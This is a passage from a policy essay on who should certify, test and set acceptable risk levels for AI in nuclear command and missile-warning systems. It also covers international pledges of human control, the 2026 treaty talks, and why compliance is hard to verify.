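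| Writing standards | The armed services, with the Pentagon's chief information officer (cybersecurity) and the National Security Agency (protecting cryptographic material) | The Pentagon's acquisition chief approves the services' safety rules |
| Testing | The armed services | NNSA votes on the safety group, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing reports independently |
| Granting exceptions | Each department, for its own rules | Neither document provides one |

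Several of the people who check the services also have to deliver weapons. The acquisition chief approves safety rules but is also responsible for buying the systems. An assistant secretary oversees the services' certification processes and also plans the stockpile's modernisation. The director of operational testing has less of a conflict and conducts independent cybersecurity assessments of new systems. But the instruction only requires the director to report problems and doesn't grant the power to keep a system out of service.

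NNSA has a vote on the Pentagon-led group that studies the safety of each weapon system, and one of its senior officials must agree or disagree with every proposed safety rule. If the Defense and Energy departments cannot settle a dispute, it goes to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of senior officials. The Department of Energy does not specify whether NNSA's objection would block a rule in the meantime. The Pentagon's acquisition chief has long chaired the Council, so the official who wants to approve a rule may preside over the dispute about it.

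A larger gap concerns warning software. The Pentagon's instruction defines a nuclear weapon system as a weapon, the means of delivering it and their supporting equipment and people. Satellites, radars and the programs that interpret their data do not obviously fit that definition. The directives for nuclear command and control are classified, including a 2019 instruction whose title refers to "minimum standards" for securing its communications. Such standards therefore exist, but the public cannot tell how strict they are or who may waive them.

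### What other states disclose

Britain divides some of the work between civil and military regulators. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which is outside the Ministry of Defence, licenses the sites where Britain builds and maintains its warheads, but it does not regulate the weapons' design. A regulator inside the ministry oversees safety in the parts of the programme that civil law exempts. A civil inspector could therefore object to how workers handle a warhead, but probably not to the software inside it.

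India has disclosed more about who decides to use nuclear weapons than about who tests the equipment. Su and colleagues describe a political council, which alone can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and an executive council that advises it. A cabinet committee reviews command arrangements, readiness, and alert and launch procedures. These reviews give elected ministers a regular opportunity to ask about new software, but it is unclear whether any independent engineer helps them judge the answers.

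The French defence ministry's ethics committee said in January 2025 that the armed forces should define clear chains of responsibility whatever functions an AI system performs. This would help investigators find out who made a bad decision, but it does not give anyone the job of testing the system beforehand.

### Who decides what risk is tolerable

Engineers commonly accept that developers should not be the only people to test their own work. Khlaaf and Myers West go further and argue that neither the builders nor the assessors of a technology should decide how much risk the public has to tolerate. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to create probabilistic risk analysis. The argument runs roughly as follows:

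1. Engineers can estimate how likely a harm is and how many people it would affect.
2. Those estimates do not show whether the risk is worth taking, because that depends on what people value.
3. In a democracy, those values should enter the decision through elected officials and regulators.
4. A technologist's role therefore ends with measuring the risk.

Starr did suggest limiting each person's risk of death from civil nuclear power to about one in 10,000 a year, similar to the everyday risks that people already accept. This is consistent with the argument as long as somebody else was free to reject his advice.

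Applying Starr's figure to nuclear war shows why the decision is political. Suppose a war would kill 100 million of a country's 340 million people. If the chance of war were one in 2,900 a year, each person's risk of dying in it would be

1/2,900 × 100/340 ≈ 1/10,000

which just meets the limit. Over fifty years, the chance of such a war would be about 1.7%. Somebody might accept a one-in-10,000 risk of dying in a car but refuse the same risk from a war that would destroy the country. Engineers separate individual risk, which is one person's yearly chance of dying, from societal risk, which is the chance of an event that kills many people at once. They can calculate both, but no calculation shows which should matter more.

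Secrecy makes public oversight difficult, because voters cannot see the test results and a public debate about a weakness could help an attacker. But publishing an acceptable level of risk does not reveal a weakness. The Energy Department already publishes its one-in-a-billion limit on accidental detonation and keeps the weapon designs secret. Elected leaders could set other limits in public and let examiners with security clearances test systems against them in private.

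Setting thresholds requires technical expertise. Officials who do not understand the technology may demand zero risk, which is impossible, or a figure that nobody can test. Technical work also contains decisions about risk that are easy to miss. For example, running 3/p trials without a failure gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, while 99% confidence would take about 50% more trials. A tester who chooses 95% to save time has accepted a greater chance of passing a bad program, perhaps without asking anyone.

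Khlaaf and Myers West are right about who should make the final decision, but the work is harder to divide than their argument suggests. Experts would have to explain the trade-offs of each option and how much evidence it needs. An accountable official could then approve both the limit and the required level of confidence, so that testers could not quietly relax either.

### AI specialists on the Nuclear Weapons Council

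The Federation of American Scientists wants STRATCOM, NNSA, two Pentagon offices and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to jointly write its proposed framework for assessing AI risks. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would put the framework into practice. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, as full members or on a subcommittee.

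The Council approves trade-offs in weapons programmes but has no member whose main job is AI, and the Pentagon's surety instruction gives the AI office no duties. An AI specialist could warn the Council, before anyone signed a contract, that a supplier's next update might invalidate the tests. Specialists could start quickly on a subcommittee, which the Council can create without a change in the law. Full membership would probably need an act of Congress.

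The plan does little to separate the four jobs, though. STRATCOM would help write and apply the framework, then use the systems that passed. It should advise, because it knows better than anyone what happens in a command post. But a commander who has waited three years for a faster warning program is not the best person to decide whether the program failed. The framework would also be a guidance document, and the proposal does not give anyone clear authority to refuse a system. The director of operational testing would be a better choice to hold that authority, with DARPA and the AI office supplying the expertise.

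### Independent fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to hold periodic, independent fail-safe reviews to minimise the risk of accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, led a US review in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the fiscal 2022 defence act.

Reviewers can work across offices. They could follow a warning from the satellite to the president and examine the intelligence, cyber and targeting software that influences the decision, a job no single weapon certifier has. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A review would bring both groups together and give them access to the same system.

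The main weakness of periodic reviews is that systems can change many times between them. If a country held a review every eight years and its supplier released two new models a year, 16 versions could enter service between reviews. Reviews therefore cannot replace testing before each important change. Governments can also ignore the recommendations, and secrecy makes this hard to notice. Requiring officials to answer every recommendation in writing, with a copy for legislators with security clearances, would help.

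Independent reviewers are also hard to find, because few people have the necessary knowledge and security clearances without having worked for the organisations under review. A team could include some former insiders, as long as they did not examine their own decisions and could not return to the programme soon afterwards. The Air Force already imposes a waiting period of at least three years on the examiners who search its software for sabotage.

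### Minimum standards in law

Congress has stated a policy on AI and nuclear safeguards but has not set a minimum level of performance. A law with firm requirements would fit Starr's view of who should decide, because elected representatives would have to vote on it. It would also outlast the officials who wrote the current rules. The Pentagon can rewrite an instruction to suit a programme that is behind schedule much more easily than it can persuade Congress to change a law.

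Legislation is a poor place for technical detail, however. Congress passes a defence act about once a year, and a required test for language models could be out of date before it took effect. Legislators also have few staff who understand both AI and nuclear command. A requirement that AI never contribute to an error, for example, would sound strong but be impossible to meet.

A better law could set the acceptable risk, name the official who must sign for it, and leave the test methods to engineers. It could also make exceptions expire after a year unless an official outside the programme renewed them and sent Congress a classified notice. Officials could list the exceptions in the annual reports on surety and certification that the Pentagon's instruction already provides for when the president or Congress requests them. The GAO audits of NNSA show that Congress's own auditors can find problems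 inside a secret programme.

### What AI companies should contribute

AI companies have information that a certifier needs, such as how they trained a model, which tests it failed and what changed in the latest version. NNSA already works on safety testing of advanced commercial models, focusing on nuclear and radiological risks. That work is useful, but it does not show that a model is reliable enough for missile warning.

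Khlaaf and Myers West do not trust AI companies to set the standard. They argue that the companies have changed the meaning of "safety case", which in engineering is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The acceptable level of risk should be set first, and the safety case should show that the system meets it. They criticise Google DeepMind, for example, for describing a safety case as a basis for setting that level. A company that sets the level after seeing how its model performs can choose one that the model will meet.

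They also reject average human performance as the standard for AI, because machines fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. The comparison is somewhat useful in missile warning, where officers already do the work. But a program that made half as many mistakes as the officers could still be more dangerous if all its copies made the same mistake at once.

A more serious worry is that corporate secrecy and military classification reinforce each other, since the company may not know how the military uses its model and the military may not know how the company trained it. To get a model approved, a company should have to give examiners with security clearances the weights, training records and known failures, and warn them before changing anything. It should not have a vote on how much risk is acceptable. Some companies may refuse these terms, leaving the military with fewer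 models to choose from, but examiners have little basis for certifying a model they cannot inspect.

These proposals could be combined. Elected leaders could set the limits, the joint group could write the standard, and testers outside the services could have the power to fail a system. Fail-safe reviews would cover dangers that arise from interactions between systems. Requests for exceptions would go to an official who would not be blamed for a late delivery.

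### Pledges of human control

Most of the people a mistaken American launch would kill live abroad and cannot vote in American elections. Khlaaf and Myers West's democratic argument applies only weakly to them, so there is also a case for limits agreed between governments. So far governments have mainly made promises about human control, and those promises cover quite different things.

| Date | Who made or adopted it | What people must control | Does it cover AI in missile warning? |
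|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear use | Yes, if the AI's role is "critical" |
| November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not clearly |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes |

The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which is not legally binding. It calls on nuclear-armed states to publish policies that keep these systems under human control, and to inform other states voluntarily about how they carry out those policies.

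The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. The United States, China, Britain and France withheld their support even though the text quotes their own pledges with approval. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) give the states' reasons in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out the possible benefits of AI, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan argued that the text ignored risks outside command systems and differences in how states run those systems and disclose information about them.

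Some of these objections are reasonable, since a rule with no exception for AI that detects broken sensors could do harm. But the resolution asks for human control and does not ban AI, so its supporters could have added a sentence about AI's benefits without weakening it. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear-armed states opposed even a non-binding text to avoid creating expectations about their behaviour.

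Governments could agree on wording and still disagree about what it means. Su and colleagues find that countries understand "human control" differently and have not fully specified which actions must be left to humans. Countries also define "nuclear command, control and communications" differently. In China the term refers mainly to software and applications, while the American definition covers a much wider set of infrastructure, so two governments could sign the same text and apply it to different equipment.

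The gap matters more as AI spreads. In March 2026, STRATCOM's commander said AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help analyse large streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He did not say AI was making decisions about nuclear use. But the 2022 pledge may apply if AI's analysis reaches the president, depending on who decides whether that analysis is "critical".

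### The talks of 2026

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. The treaty's members met in New York in April and May 2026 to review progress but did not agree on a final document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes much of the failure to a dispute between the United States and Iran, which had little to do with AI.

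Even a successful conference would not have produced a rule on AI. Negotiators had already removed the language on AI in nuclear command from the draft, and Russia alone had opposed it in earlier versions, according to InDepthNews. The final draft did include a useful proposal for the five states to discuss their national reports in person with the other members at the next review conference, in 2031, where diplomats could have asked what human control meant in practice.

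The five states also hold informal talks, known as the P5 process. Officials met in New York in October 2026, but no government has described what they discussed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). France, which chairs the process, had proposed topics including strategic risks and nuclear testing. Privacy may help officials speak frankly about software faults. But the process has produced no tangible results on arms control since it began in 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

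On 19 November 2026, the presidents of the United States, China and Russia announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps for managing those risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The dialogue still gives the three countries a chance to discuss narrower questions, such as whether to allow AI to confirm a missile attack.

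### What states could share safely

Safety goals are probably the easiest thing to share. A state could announce a limit on accidental launches without revealing how its warning system works or giving an adversary anything to attack. Other governments could not confirm that the state met its goal, but its own legislators and auditors could ask for the evidence.

States could also exchange test methods without exchanging results. For example, engineers might describe a test that feeds false signs of an attack into one sensor channel, and practise it on a fictional warning system with invented data. A country that adopted the method would make everyone safer, including its rivals, without having to admit that its equipment had ever failed.

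Incident notices need more care. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, and this could create a risk of nuclear war. A modern version could cover false alarms caused by AI. If a faulty update led one side to start its bombers' engines, a quick message could explain why and make the other side less likely to respond.

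A detailed notice could expose a weakness, though. If a state admitted, "Our model mistakes this kind of cloud for a missile," an adversary could use that information to cause another false alarm. It would usually be enough to say, "A software fault caused a false alarm, and we are returning our aircraft to normal." The receiving state might suspect a trick, so these messages would work best if both sides had already used the channel for routine exercises and found the messages accurate.

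A government could make a unilateral declaration without negotiating, for instance that no AI model would confirm an attack or carry out a launch order. Domestic officials could check such a prohibition more easily than a general promise of human control. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly argues that agreements must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

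### Why compliance is hard to verify

Satellite images can show how many missile silos a state has, but not which software is running in its command posts. Inspectors could find no AI on the computers, and the staff could install it that evening. The state could show inspectors its source code, but the code might reveal how to deceive the state's sensors or block its launch orders.

Cryptography offers only partial help. A state could give inspectors a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its approved software. On a later visit, they could recalculate the fingerprint to confirm that the software had not changed, without reading it. But a match would not show what the software did or rule out that officers were following advice from another program.

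Human control is even harder to inspect than software because it depends on how people behave under pressure. An officer might have the authority to reject an AI system's warning but never use it. Inspectors could watch an exercise, but the host could choose its most sceptical officers to take part.

Nuclear tests can be hard to verify, and software is harder still because it produces no seismic signal that outsiders could detect from beyond a secure building. The United States alleges that China set off a nuclear explosion in June 2020 with a force of about 10 tons of TNT. The allegation remains unconfirmed despite an international network of sensors built to detect such explosions, and American officials argue that the test-ban treaty's monitoring system cannot detect every violation.

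Unverifiable promises can be worth making when each state has its own reason to keep them. Every government wants to avoid launching its own weapons by accident, so it benefits from separating test data from live warnings even if its rivals don't. Promises that slow a state down are less dependable. Su and colleagues warn that the fear of falling behind may push states to automate more. If one government suspects that another has secretly cut its decision time from ten minutes to four, it may abandon its own safeguards to keep up.

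### The example of civil nuclear regulators

Civil regulators have agreed on more than the nuclear-armed states have. In September 2024, the regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada published joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advise the industry to build on existing safety and security engineering, pay attention to the people and organisations that use AI, and manage a model throughout its life. The scrutiny an application needs depends largely on how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has.

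The regulators had an easier task. A safer reactor in Ontario does not put Britain at a disadvantage, and each regulator has the legal power to inspect plants in its own country. The regulators also agreed on principles, which leave more room for interpretation than thresholds do. For example, a plant operator could claim to have considered human factors without proving that its staff would catch a particular number of errors.

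A similar agreement would still suit nuclear weapons. The three regulators did not need to inspect one another's plants, because each could apply the shared principles under its own laws. Nuclear-armed states could each apply a common list of tests in the same way, although outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a military regulator was enforcing them.

Britain and the United States could start, because they have exchanged nuclear weapons information under a treaty since 1958 and Britain's submarines carry American-built Trident missiles. They could try the tests on their own systems, remove anything classified and offer the unclassified version to France, China and Russia through the P5 process. Those governments could then use the tests without letting a foreign inspector into a command post.
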